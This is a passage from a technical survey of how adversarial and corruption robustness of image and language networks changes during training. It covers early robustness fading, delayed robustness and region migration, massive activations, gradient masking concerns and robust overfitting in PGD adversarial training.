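A rising upper bound doesn't show that vulnerability itself must rise, so the growth with t doesn't prove the trade-off between clean and attacked accuracy that Ennadir and colleagues infer from it. Under their assumptions, training converges, so for two layers whose initial and final weights all have norm 1, the limit from step 1 settles at ε. After ten epochs, however, their formula gives about 9.4 million times ε, and this value quadruples with each further epoch.

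They note that 2ᵗ can be replaced by (1 + ηL)ᵗ, which is roughly 1 + tηL when the learning rate is small. This makes the growth look linear, but the approximation holds only if tηL is also small. With ηL = 0.01 and 300 epochs, the exact factor is about 20, while the approximation gives 4. With either factor, the bound keeps growing after the weights have stopped changing.

With one more assumption, the trend reverses. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some amount μ in every direction, Ennadir and colleagues obtain

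γ = ε · product over i of ( (1 − μ/L)ᵗ · ‖W₀,ᵢ‖ + 2 · ‖W*,ᵢ‖ )

For the same two layers and μ/L = 0.1, this bound falls from 9ε at the start to 4.5ε after 20 epochs. The loss of a multilayer network generally isn't strongly convex, so this version doesn't describe practical training either. Whether the bound rises or falls during training depends on which formula's assumptions are used. Both formulas are about how much the output changes, and that amount grows if training scales up all the outputs, even when no label becomes easier to change.

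The predicted effect of initialization has more direct support. Larger initial weights raise the bound, and in the experiments a wider spread of initial weights increased the difference between clean and attacked accuracy. At budgets of 30% and 40%, the spread changed this difference by 5 to 15 points. In an ordinary network trained on MNIST, different initialization methods led to similar clean accuracy, but accuracy under PGD at a radius of 0.1 varied by about 60 points. Low clean accuracy can't explain that variation. However, the MNIST experiment compares networks after training, so it doesn't show how robustness changes from epoch to epoch.

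### Clean and corrupted features compared by layer

In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied natural corruptions of images, such as noise, blur and changes in contrast. They used a ResNet-18, which has an initial stem followed by four stages. Throughout training, they compared the features (internal activations) that each part produced for clean images with those it produced for corrupted copies.

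They used two measures. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares how a set of images relate to one another in two sets of features. In its common linear form, it is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where X and Y hold the clean and corrupted features, with one row per image and each column's average subtracted. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if they are linearly unrelated. The other measure, mutual information, estimates how much the corrupted features reveal about the clean ones.

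In the stem and the first stage, CKA declined progressively during training, and declined more under severe corruption. In deeper stages, it fluctuated without such a decline. Mutual information also fell in the early layers but hardly changed in the fourth stage. Yang and colleagues call this pattern robustness fading. It occurs in features near the input, so it doesn't by itself show that the whole network became less accurate on corrupted images.

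To test whether the difference matters to a finished network, Yang and colleagues also took the shallow layers (those nearest the input) from early, intermediate and late epochs, froze them and retrained the rest of the network. When the shallow layers came from early epochs, the loss changed more gently when they perturbed the input. This is stronger evidence than the feature similarity, because the deeper layers could adapt fully in every case.

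### Freezing or restoring the first layers

Yang and colleagues proposed two remedies. Early-Phase Stabilization (EPS) freezes the shallow layers at a chosen epoch and continues to train the deeper ones. Asymmetric Weight Reversion (AWR) trains all the layers for longer, then resets the shallow ones to an earlier checkpoint and trains them at a much lower learning rate.

They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs and tested it on ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of the test images. Accuracy was 39.2% with standard training, 42.5% with EPS and 43.1% with AWR. They also trained five other networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives clean accuracy and mean corruption error (lower is better), which measures errors on corrupted images relative to a reference network, averaged over four corrupted test sets.

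| Network | Clean accuracy: standard, EPS, AWR | Corruption error: standard, EPS, AWR |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 84.6%, 84.2%, 84.2% | 94.2, 92.6, 92.7 |
| WideResNet-50 | 85.6%, 84.9%, 85.3% | 88.0, 77.2, 76.5 |
| MobileViT-S | 85.4%, 85.8%, 85.2% | 89.8, 89.2, 88.5 |
| EfficientFormer-L1 | 91.6%, 92.5%, 92.0% | 71.4, 66.7, 70.1 |
| MambaOut-femto | 94.1%, 93.4%, 93.1% | 60.2, 56.9, 58.4 |

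Clean accuracy changed by at most one point, which accounts for little of the improvement. The benefit was large only for WideResNet-50. On the full ImageNet dataset, Yang and colleagues combined each remedy with five standard augmentation or regularization methods. Corruption error fell by 0.5 to 1.9 in all ten combinations, but clean accuracy fell by about 2 to 2.6 points in nine of them.

The timing results raise doubts about whether robustness emerges during training. Yang and colleagues froze the shallow layers of a ResNet-18 at different epochs from 0 to 40. Every choice improved on standard training, though robustness declined slightly with later freezing. In their algorithm, freezing at epoch 0 leaves the shallow layers with their random initial weights. AWR also worked with early checkpoints from anywhere between epochs 0 and 30. The shallow layers may therefore not need to learn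 anything robust first. A simpler explanation that fits these results is that prolonged training of the first layers makes a network more sensitive to corruption.

### Corruption and attack

Yang and colleagues measured robustness to image corruptions such as noise, blur and contrast changes, not to adversarial attacks. These corruptions don't depend on the network, whereas an attacker searches for the perturbation that most harms a particular network. Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST results showed how much the effects of the two kinds of perturbation can differ. The ImageNet-C gains therefore don't show that EPS or AWR would help against PGD, and the decline in CKA doesn't show that adversarial robustness fell.

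Robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions can move in opposite directions. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, found that adversarial training made a VGG16 network more robust to noise but less robust to fog and low contrast. Average robustness over many corruptions could therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to attacks.

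One advantage of corruption tests is that the same corrupted images can fairly test every checkpoint in a training run, because they are made without using any network's weights. Gradient masking doesn't affect these tests either.

### Early networks that have learned little

Early in training, a network whose outputs barely vary will seldom change its answers under attack. A robustness measure that counts unchanged answers, whether or not they are correct, will then show robustness falling as soon as the network begins to learn.

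A similar objection applies to CKA. CKA ignores scale, so small activations alone don't raise it. But a randomly initialized first layer applies random filters to the image, so its features for a clean image and its corrupted version may be similar simply because the images are similar. High CKA at the start of training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the layer has learned to recognize anything robustly.

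Ennadir and colleagues plotted clean accuracy, attacked accuracy, and the difference between them. The two accuracy curves are more informative than the difference, as the invented numbers below show.

| Epoch | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 14% | 0 |
| 10 | 50% | 42% | 8 |
| 50 | 78% | 60% | 18 |
| 300 | 80% | 52% | 28 |

Up to epoch 50, the network's accuracy rises both with and without an attack. Its useful robustness declines only between epochs 50 and 300, when attacked accuracy falls by 8 points while clean accuracy rises. The gap between clean and attacked accuracy grows throughout training, so by that measure alone the untrained network would seem the most robust, even though it gives fewer correct answers under attack than the network at epoch 50.

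Ennadir and colleagues report this pattern on Cora and CiteSeer. Low early accuracy can't explain it, because an inaccurate network would also have low accuracy under attack. If their attacks were equally strong at every epoch, the network at the peak resisted them better than the final one. Yang and colleagues' retraining experiment and remedies also avoid the problem because they compare fully trained networks, but their CKA and mutual information curves don't avoid it.

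### Matching checkpoints by clean accuracy

A more general control compares each checkpoint with other networks of the same clean accuracy. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) does this for out-of-distribution data, meaning test data from a different source than the training data. Across many models, accuracy on such data follows a straight line when plotted against ordinary test accuracy. The paper defines effective robustness as how far a model lies above that line.

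A network can lose effective robustness during training even as its out-of-distribution accuracy rises. Suppose the line predicts that out-of-distribution accuracy is 15 points below ordinary accuracy. A checkpoint with 70% ordinary accuracy and 62% out-of-distribution accuracy has an effective robustness of 7 points, because the line predicts 55%. If training ends at 80% ordinary accuracy and 65% out-of-distribution accuracy, effective robustness is zero, although out-of-distribution accuracy is 3 points higher than at the checkpoint.

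Andreassen and colleagues found that models pre-trained on larger datasets had effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but lost it by convergence. Models with effective robustness also correctly classified 10% of the examples that no other model in the comparison got right. Low accuracy or constant outputs couldn't produce either result.

The same method would work for adversarial attacks. Two checkpoints from one run seldom have the same clean accuracy before the plateau, so the experimenter would train smaller networks, or networks with less data, to completion. These networks would give a line showing the robust accuracy expected at each level of clean accuracy. Early checkpoints of a larger network would count as unusually robust only if they lay above this line. It would also help to test only images that both networks classify correctly.

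Clean accuracy can also fall late in training, in which case overfitting may explain a loss of robustness. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) tracked fine-tuning on clip art and real photographs, and found that accuracy declined slightly after convergence on both familiar and out-of-distribution images. The paper attributes this decline to overfitting rather than to the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness that it found under adversarial attack.

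### Which features the network learns first

One explanation for early robustness is that networks first learn robust features, which continue to indicate the correct label under attack, and later add non-robust ones. A non-robust feature also predicts the label on clean images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse it with a small perturbation. Benz and colleagues tested this explanation with a measure called local input gradient similarity, or LIGS. It is the average cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image x and the gradient at a slightly perturbed copy:

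LIGS = average of [ ∇L(x) · ∇L(x + ν) / ( ‖∇L(x)‖ · ‖∇L(x + ν)‖ ) ]

where ν is usually Gaussian noise. A value near 1 means that the loss is almost linear around the image, which tends to accompany robustness. Because LIGS uses only the gradients' directions, it isn't distorted when growing confidence shrinks their length.

Benz and colleagues found that LIGS fell during standard training, whether they perturbed the images with random noise, FGSM or PGD. But LIGS, like CKA, doesn't measure whether the network's answers are correct. They describe training as starting with high LIGS and low accuracy, so the fall alone could reflect an untrained network becoming more complex.

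Their experiment with conflicting features is a better test. They built a dataset in which an image's robust features pointed to one label and its non-robust features to another, so they could tell from the network's answers which features it was using. The network learned the robust features first, then partly forgot them as it learned the non-robust ones. If the early network had learned nothing useful, it would have followed neither, so this result supports the existence of an early stage in which the network is both useful and robust. The dataset was artificial, however, and the order may differ for other data.

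*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) gives a theoretical example in which standard training never produces a robust network, so stopping early would not recover one. It analyses a simplified network and artificial data with robust and non-robust features. Under standard training, the non-robust features dominate from the early stage. When the network has learned them strongly, its alignment with the robust features is still at most of the order of polylog(d)/√d, where d is the number of dimensions and polylog(d) is a power of log d. This bound approaches zero as d grows, and it still holds later, when the network classifies the training data confidently.

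## Standard training continued long after the training set is fitted

Some networks seem to become robust only if ordinary training continues long after they have fitted the training set, the opposite of the early robustness described in the last section. The first reports measured this mainly with PGD attacks, at radii up to 0.20. Later work with AutoAttack also found that robustness improved late in training, but on colour images it used a radius less than a tenth of the usual one. In another experiment, a CIFAR-10 network attacked at a larger radius lost robustness as training went on.

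### Grokking and delayed robustness

In grokking, a network fits its training examples while still doing badly on new ones, and only much later starts to classify new examples correctly. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Other researchers then produced it on MNIST by starting training with unusually large weights.

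Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, asked whether robustness could rise late even when test accuracy had risen at the normal time. They call this delayed robustness. After every training step, they made new adversarial examples from the test images using PGD with l-infinity radii of 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.13, 0.16 and 0.20. The attack took 10 steps of 0.0156 each, or 100 steps on MNIST. Making new examples each time avoids the transfer problem in the LeNet comparison.

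Their most striking result comes from a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with standard initial weights, no weight decay and no batch normalization (a common type of layer, discussed below). Robust accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 steps and nearly matched test accuracy after 200,000. They trained this kind of network with batch sizes from 64 to 512, so 200,000 steps would be 256 to 2,048 epochs, depending on the batch size.

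A network with four layers of 200 neurons, trained on only 1,000 MNIST digits, also began to gain robust accuracy after about 10,000 steps, by which time it had seen each digit 2,000 times. Humayun and colleagues report the same delay in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in a ResNet18 trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and in a small language model trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare. For the language model, the attacker changed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the characters inside the network.

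### Counting the boundaries near a data point

The proposed explanation concerns how a network divides its input space. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron applies this function to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The points where this total is zero form the neuron's boundary. The neuron outputs zero on one side of the boundary, and its output changes linearly with the input on the other.

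Together, the boundaries of all the neurons cut the input space into linear regions. Within one region no neuron switches on or off, so the whole network reduces to

f(x) = A·x + b

with a fixed matrix A and a fixed vector b. Crossing a boundary changes A, b or both. These boundaries are different from the decision boundary.

Local complexity is the number of neuron boundaries that cross a small neighbourhood of a data point. For example, consider an input with two numbers, x = (0.5, 0.2), and four points around it at a distance of 0.1. Neuron A computes x₁ − 0.55 and neuron B computes x₁ + x₂ − 1.

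| Point | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2) | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| (0.4, 0.2) | −0.15 | −0.4 |
| (0.5, 0.3) | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| (0.5, 0.1) | −0.05 | −0.4 |

Neuron A is positive at one point and negative at the other three, so its boundary crosses the neighbourhood. Neuron B is negative at all four, so its boundary doesn't, and the local complexity is 1. If further training changes neuron A to x₁ − 0.8, its values become −0.2, −0.4, −0.3 and −0.3. The local complexity then falls to 0, and the network is linear throughout the neighbourhood.

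For real networks, Humayun and colleagues usually chose 25 random perpendicular directions and took two points along each, 0.005 from the image on either side. They passed these 50 points through the network and added up the crossings in every layer. The method is approximate because it can miss boundaries that pass between the points and because deeper layers distort the neighbourhood. On an MNIST network, its counts followed the same trend as an exact count of the regions.

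### Region migration

Local complexity typically goes through three phases during training. It falls soon after the start, except in some networks with large initial weights. It then rises as boundaries gather around the data, usually until the network has fitted the training set. Much later it falls again, and in Humayun and colleagues' experiments this second fall always came before the late rise in test accuracy or robustness.

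In the MNIST network, local complexity also fell around random points, so the neuron boundaries had not simply scattered. Humayun and colleagues located them by computing the exact linear regions on two-dimensional slices through the input space. Late in training, the neuron boundaries had crowded around the decision boundary, leaving large linear regions around the training images. The researchers call this region migration. In one network, two slices near the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions, while two slices of equal area farther away contained about 32,000 and 33,000.

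This arrangement is consistent with a classifier whose output changes very little around each image and steeply between classes. But Humayun and colleagues say they don't know why the migration happens so late and offer no theory that predicts the three phases.

Fewer boundaries near an image also don't guarantee that the image is robust. A linear classifier has no neuron boundaries, so its local complexity is zero everywhere, yet it can be easy to attack. Within a region, robustness depends on how steep the function is compared with the logit margin. Humayun and colleagues also usually counted crossings much closer to the image than an attack can move it. An l-infinity perturbation of 0.03 can move a CIFAR-10 image by an l2 distance of 1.66, about 330 times the distance they usually used. They report similar trends for larger neighbourhoods, though their approximation becomes less reliable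 there.

Patel and Montúfar (2024), a separate group, replicated the result and supplied part of the missing theory in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*. They trained a four-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images, starting from weights twice the standard size. Late in training, local complexity fell and robustness rose.

Their theory links local complexity to total variation, which they define as the average length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. Leaving out some small correction terms, they prove that

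total variation ≤ K · C · local complexity

where K is a constant and C is the steepest slope of any part of the network that follows a hidden layer. (They define local complexity as an average density of boundaries, so its values differ from the counts above.) A fall in local complexity therefore forces the gradients to shrink only if C doesn't grow in the meantime. Patel and Montúfar say that the bound may not fully explain what happens during training, and they show cases in which the two quantities are related in a more complicated way.

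For a network with a single input number, a low enough total variation provably rules out adversarial examples. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the label changes where the output crosses zero, and the output at some input is 0.5. If the total variation, which here is the average size of the slope, is 0.3, the output can change by at most 0.3, so it can't reach zero. With thousands of input numbers, however, an attacker can move an image away from the realistic images used to compute the average, to places where the slope may be much steeper.

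### A few very large activations

Fahradyan and colleagues propose massive activations as a cause of region migration. These are a few internal activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the others. Large language models often contain them, and Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in image networks, including a ResNet18, vision transformers and a simple network trained on MNIST. The largest reached about 15,000 in the ResNet18 and 6,000 in a small GPT-style language model trained on Shakespeare. Massive activations appeared during training at about the time local complexity fell and robust accuracy rose.

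The argument starts from the distance between a layer's input x and a neuron's boundary:

distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where w holds the neuron's weights and b its constant. Take w = (0.6, 0.8), b = 0 and x = (1, −0.5). The distance is |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.2. If the first activation grows from 1 to 100, the distance becomes |60 − 0.4| = 59.6, and a small perturbation can no longer switch the neuron on or off. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a large enough activation has this effect on every neuron in a layer, provided that each neuron gives it enough weight. Many modern networks have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, so an activation that becomes massive in an early layer can persist and affect the later ones.

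The proof covers simple residual networks without attention or normalization layers, and it concerns only neuron boundaries. A neuron that is always off blocks a perturbation, but one that is always on passes it along, no matter how far away its boundary is.

To test whether the massive activations matter, the researchers set them to zero in trained networks and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. They measured robustness as consistency, the share of predictions that the attack left unchanged.

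| Network | Activations set to zero | Clean accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (vision transformer) | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| | 4 largest | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| | 4 random | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT on Shakespeare | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| | 4 largest | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| | 4 random | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M (language model) | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483.28 |
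| | 6 largest | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,255.83 |
| | 6 random | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,517.70 |

Removing the largest activations raised local complexity and lowered consistency in all three networks, as the explanation predicts. But the GPT also lost 37.5 points of clean accuracy, and Pythia lost about half of its accuracy. A damaged network may be less sure of its answers, which would make them easier to change regardless of what happens to the boundaries. The random control doesn't rule this out, because typical activations are tiny compared with massive ones, so zeroing them is a much smaller intervention.

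Shrinking the massive activations gradually would be a better test. If consistency fell well before clean accuracy did, general damage would be a less likely explanation. Fahradyan and colleagues shrank the dominant activation in steps in their MNIST network, and neuron boundaries moved closer to the data points, but they used this experiment to examine the boundaries rather than robustness.

Massive activations may not be the only cause. In a network without residual connections, they appeared in the first layer but faded in later ones. Humayun and colleagues' four-layer MNIST network also had no residual connections, yet its robustness rose late in training.

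Fahradyan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. In the model with 1.4 billion weights, massive activations and robust accuracy rose together as local complexity fell. This happened relatively early in training, so it isn't a clear case of delayed robustness. They suggest that the very large training set sped up the process. Final robustness can also be low. At a radius of 0.001, Pythia 160M kept only 6.64% of its predictions under attack, so its robust accuracy was at most 6.64%.

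### Could gradient masking explain the first results?

Humayun and colleagues' ResNet18 result is surprising enough that gradient masking may explain it. Their smallest perturbation radius, 0.03, is close to the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, at which normally trained networks have almost no robust accuracy in other studies. Even adversarial training usually leaves a wide difference between clean and robust accuracy. The difference was 38 points in Gupta and colleagues' large network, but the ResNet18's clean and robust accuracy became almost equal without adversarial training.

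The training method also made masking more likely. The ResNet18 was trained with cross-entropy, according to Fahradyan and colleagues, who followed the 2024 set-up. It had no weight decay, so its logit margins could keep growing throughout training, which can make the gradients vanish. Yang, Sun and colleagues gave the same reason for the apparent robustness of their super-fitted networks.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers for voting data, found this problem in ordinary trained networks. Two of its networks, a small convolutional one and a ResNet-20, gave attackers gradients of exactly zero. The networks often assigned a probability of 1 to one class and 0 to the other, and the paper attributes the zero gradients to limited numerical precision. Modifying one of AutoAttack's loss functions overcame the problem.

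The attack also used too few steps. Ten steps of 0.0156 move a pixel value by at most 0.156, so an attack that starts from the original image can't reach a radius of 0.16 or 0.20. The two radii are then the same test, and robust accuracy at 0.20 looks higher than it should.

These concerns apply less to the MNIST network. The attack on it took 100 steps, and judging by Fahradyan and colleagues' description of the set-up, it was trained with squared error. This loss penalizes outputs that overshoot their targets, so training cannot keep lowering it by raising the network's margins.

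AutoAttack provides a more direct check for masking. Fahradyan and colleagues describe the 2024 study as using only PGD, but that study's appendix also has a plot in which robustness to AutoAttack and test accuracy both rise late in training. The plot's caption gives neither the dataset nor the radius. In Fahradyan and colleagues' own experiments, image networks became more robust late in training even under the full AutoAttack, including Square, so masking is an unlikely explanation for those gains. The evidence is weaker for the language models, which they tested without Square.

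### The radii used with AutoAttack

Fahradyan and colleagues confirmed late gains on CIFAR-10 only at a much smaller radius than Humayun and colleagues had used. In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tested a radius between the two. Three of the paper's four authors had also written the 2024 study. They trained a convolutional network on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images for 36,000 steps (9,000 epochs) with weight decay, and its robustness under AutoAttack declined as training progressed.

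| Network | Attack | l-infinity radius | Radius in steps of 1/255 | Robust accuracy late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humayun and colleagues, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.03–0.20 | 8–51 | Rises |
| Walker and colleagues, convolutional network on CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 0.016 | 4 | Falls |
| Fahradyan and colleagues, ResNet18 and ViT Tiny on CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 0.0025 | 0.6 | Rises |
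| Humayun and colleagues, MNIST | PGD | 0.03–0.20 | 8–51 | Rises |
| Fahradyan and colleagues, MNIST | AutoAttack | 0.03 | 8 | Rises |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.0025 is smaller than the difference between two neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Even a real gain at this radius can offer little protection, because changing each value by one level already exceeds it. On MNIST, AutoAttack confirmed a late gain at 0.03, the smallest of the original radii, but this is only a tenth of the radius researchers often use for those digits.

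The language-model radii, 0.01 for the GPT and 0.001 for Pythia 160M, are not on this scale because they apply to embeddings. Most small changes to an embedding don't correspond to any other character or word, so robustness to them is different from robustness to altered text.

The CIFAR-10 results could all be correct if, for example, a network's smallest adversarial perturbations grew from 0.001 to 0.004 during training. This would raise robust accuracy at 0.0025 but leave it near zero at 0.03, so the high PGD accuracy at 0.03 would come from gradient masking. Running AutoAttack on the original ResNet18 at 10,000 and 200,000 steps, with several radii between 0.0025 and 0.03, would test this, as would using adversarial examples made on another CIFAR-10 network. If the late checkpoint misclassified more of those examples than of the PGD examples made with its own gradients, PGD would have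 missed errors.

### Why one network lost robustness

Walker and colleagues explain their result through the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that relates each output to each input. Within a linear region it is the matrix A from the formula above. Suppose that b is zero and that all the outputs depend on the image x through a single weighted sum v·x. The label then changes when the sum changes sign, and the shortest perturbation that achieves this has length

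v·x / ‖v‖ = ‖x‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between v and x. For an image of length 10, the shortest perturbation has length 1 if cos θ is 0.1, but length 10 if v points in exactly the same direction as x. In the second case, the attacker has to erase the whole image. The calculation holds only as long as the perturbed image stays in the same linear region, so both large regions and a well-aligned Jacobian would help.

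If b is zero and the size of the Jacobian has a fixed limit, the training loss is provably lowest when the Jacobian lines up with the training images. Ordinary training sets no such limit, so the network can lower its loss by making the Jacobian larger instead. Weight decay restrains the Jacobian's size only indirectly. In the CIFAR-10 run with weight decay, alignment stayed low and robustness fell. When a direct penalty on the Jacobian's size replaced weight decay, both rose.

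On artificial data, weight decay was enough to produce robustness to noise late in training. Each example had 40,000 numbers, of which only the first two determined the label. The network memorized 400 training examples, then learned the rule, and later became robust to noise in the other 39,998 numbers. A Jacobian penalty made this robustness appear considerably earlier. Because the noise was random, the experiment doesn't show that robustness to adversarial attacks also emerges late in training.

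### Whether networks "always" grok

Humayun and colleagues' experiments include exceptions to the claim in their title. When they added batch normalization to the CIFAR-10 networks, delayed robustness did not occur or came much later. Batch normalization takes each neuron's weighted sum, subtracts its average over the current batch, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. They argue that centring the sums keeps neuron boundaries close to the training data, which works against region migration. In a ResNet18 with batch normalization trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising and showed no sign of migration.

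This is a large exception, because ResNets normally include batch normalization. Fahradyan and colleagues left it out of their ResNet18 for this reason. In their transformers, they kept layer normalization, which rescales each example separately. Robustness still rose late, so the effect seems to depend on the kind of normalization.

Larger batches, wider or deeper networks and more training data all made region migration or the gain in robustness happen earlier, while more randomly labelled examples delayed the migration. Weight decay sped up the migration in some cases and delayed it in others. Humayun and colleagues trained only with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, and left plain stochastic gradient descent to future work.

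Parts of the paper use "always" in a narrower claim, that the rise and later fall of local complexity always leads to delayed generalization or robustness. Walker and colleagues did not report local complexity for their CIFAR-10 network, so its loss of robustness doesn't test the narrower claim. It does count against the broader claim that any network will become robust if trained long enough, although a supporter could reply that 36,000 steps were too few. Without a prediction of when robustness should improve, no finite run could refute the broader claim.

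Robustness that rises late in training may not last. In an MNIST network that started with weights eight times the normal size, robustness rose and fell repeatedly, and the neuron boundaries were most concentrated around the decision boundary at each peak.

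## Multi-step adversarial training: robust accuracy peaks and then falls

The networks in the last section trained only on clean images, and any robustness they gained was a by-product of very long training. Adversarial training aims at robustness directly, by training on multi-step attacks such as PGD. After a certain point, though, the network keeps getting more robust on its training images while getting less robust on new ones. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting in 2020 and found it on all four datasets they tried. Stopping training early worked so well that it erased the apparent advantage of a leading newer method. Researchers have proposed several causes but don't yet have the evidence to single one out.

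### A peak just after the learning rate falls

In their main experiment, Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many more channels per layer than usual, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of 10 at epochs 100 and 150. For every batch, they generated new adversarial examples using ten PGD steps of size 2/255 within an l-infinity radius of 8/255. They used the same kind of attack to measure robustness on the test images.

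Robust test error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. It then climbed, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs. Robust error on the training images fell throughout.

Clean accuracy did not fall with robust accuracy. The network classified 86.1% of clean test images correctly at its most robust checkpoint and 86.6% at the end of training, but the share of those correct answers that stayed correct under attack fell from 66% to 56%. The whole loss in robust accuracy came from correct answers becoming easier to change, which the training-validation gap on clean images would not reveal.

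Imperfect transfer of attacks between checkpoints can't explain the rise in robust error, because each point on the curve comes from attacking the network at that stage of training. Gradient masking late in training can't explain it either, because masking would make the final network look more robust than it is.

### The same pattern on four datasets

The next table adds three datasets to CIFAR-10. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-100 has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The "best" columns describe the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error, and the "final" columns give averages over the last five epochs.

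| Dataset | Norm and radius | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Clean error, best | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | l-infinity, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| SVHN | l2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
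| CIFAR-100 | l2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 39.9% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet | l2, see below | 63.0% | 94.8% | 40.1% | 63.2% |

Robust error rose in every row. On the three smaller datasets it rose by 1.2 to 8.2 points, and it rose more for l-infinity attacks than for l2 attacks on the same images. Clean error fell slightly over the same period in five of those six rows, as in the main experiment.

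ImageNet shows the largest rises in robust error, of 22.8 and 31.8 points, but they are harder to interpret. Rice and colleagues started with two published networks that were already robust and trained them further at a low learning rate. The curves were so noisy that they plotted averages over ten epochs, and the final l-infinity error has a standard deviation of almost 9 points. Clean error also rose steeply, but that explains only part of the rise in robust error, because the share of correct answers that survived an l-infinity attack also fell, from about 59% to 29%.

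The l2 radius for ImageNet is uncertain. The study gives it as 76/255 in the tables, 128/255 in the main text, and 3 in an appendix, which also describes seven steps of 0.5. Rice and colleagues' published conference version still has both 76/255 and 128/255. A radius of 3 is the most plausible. It equals 765/255, so the tables may have lost a digit, and a single step of 0.5 would overshoot a radius of 76/255, or about 0.3.

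### Learning-rate schedules

Since the peak on CIFAR-10 follows the first cut in the learning rate, the abrupt cut might be what causes the overfitting. Rice and colleagues tested this with a smaller network, a ResNet-18, and four gentler schedules:

- a reduction of 0.01 every 50 epochs, over 500 epochs
- a straight line from 0.1 down to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150
- a cosine curve from 0.1 down to zero
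- a cycle that rises to 0.2 and then returns to zero

The curves became smoother, but robust overfitting remained, and none of the four schedules reached as low an error as the abrupt cut. On SVHN, where training started at a learning rate of 0.01, robust error began to rise before the learning rate was first cut. With l2 attacks, it rose from the ninth epoch. Rice and colleagues suggest that overfitting starts once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs started below it.

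A low rate also produces the peak. The best robust error was 49.3% when the rate was cut to 0.05, 47.8% at 0.03, 46.7% at 0.01 and 46.0% at 0.006. Small steps let the network first settle into a more robust solution and then overfit.

Lengthening the cyclic schedule from 200 to 300 epochs made both the best and the final checkpoints less robust. Humayun and colleagues reported delayed robustness in a ResNet18 after 200,000 steps. The 500-epoch schedule ran for nearly as long, about 195,000 steps, but its robust accuracy still ended below its peak. This doesn't rule out a much later recovery, because the learning rate was at its lowest for only the last 50 epochs.

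A short schedule can end training when robust accuracy is at its peak. With single-step FGSM training, 50 epochs on a cyclic learning-rate schedule gave a final robust error of 53.2%. A 200-epoch run with abrupt learning-rate cuts reached a robust error of 53.7% at best and finished at 59.8%. The number of epochs has to be about right, since the network underperforms with too few and overfits with too many.

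### What theory can derive about the curve

For much simpler models, theory can now predict the whole curve of adversarial risk, the average loss under attack. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) studies models whose output depends on the input only through one weighted sum. The inputs come from two Gaussian distributions, and every training step uses a new random example. As the number of dimensions grows, the measured risk approaches the solution of a system of differential equations, so the equations predict the curve without a training run.

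One result concerns the learning rate. Suppose the model predicts a number y from an input a as the weighted sum X·a, where X holds the weights, and the attacker may change a by an l2 distance of up to δ. The largest change the attacker can cause in the sum is δ‖X‖, so the error under attack is

|X·a − y| + δ‖X‖

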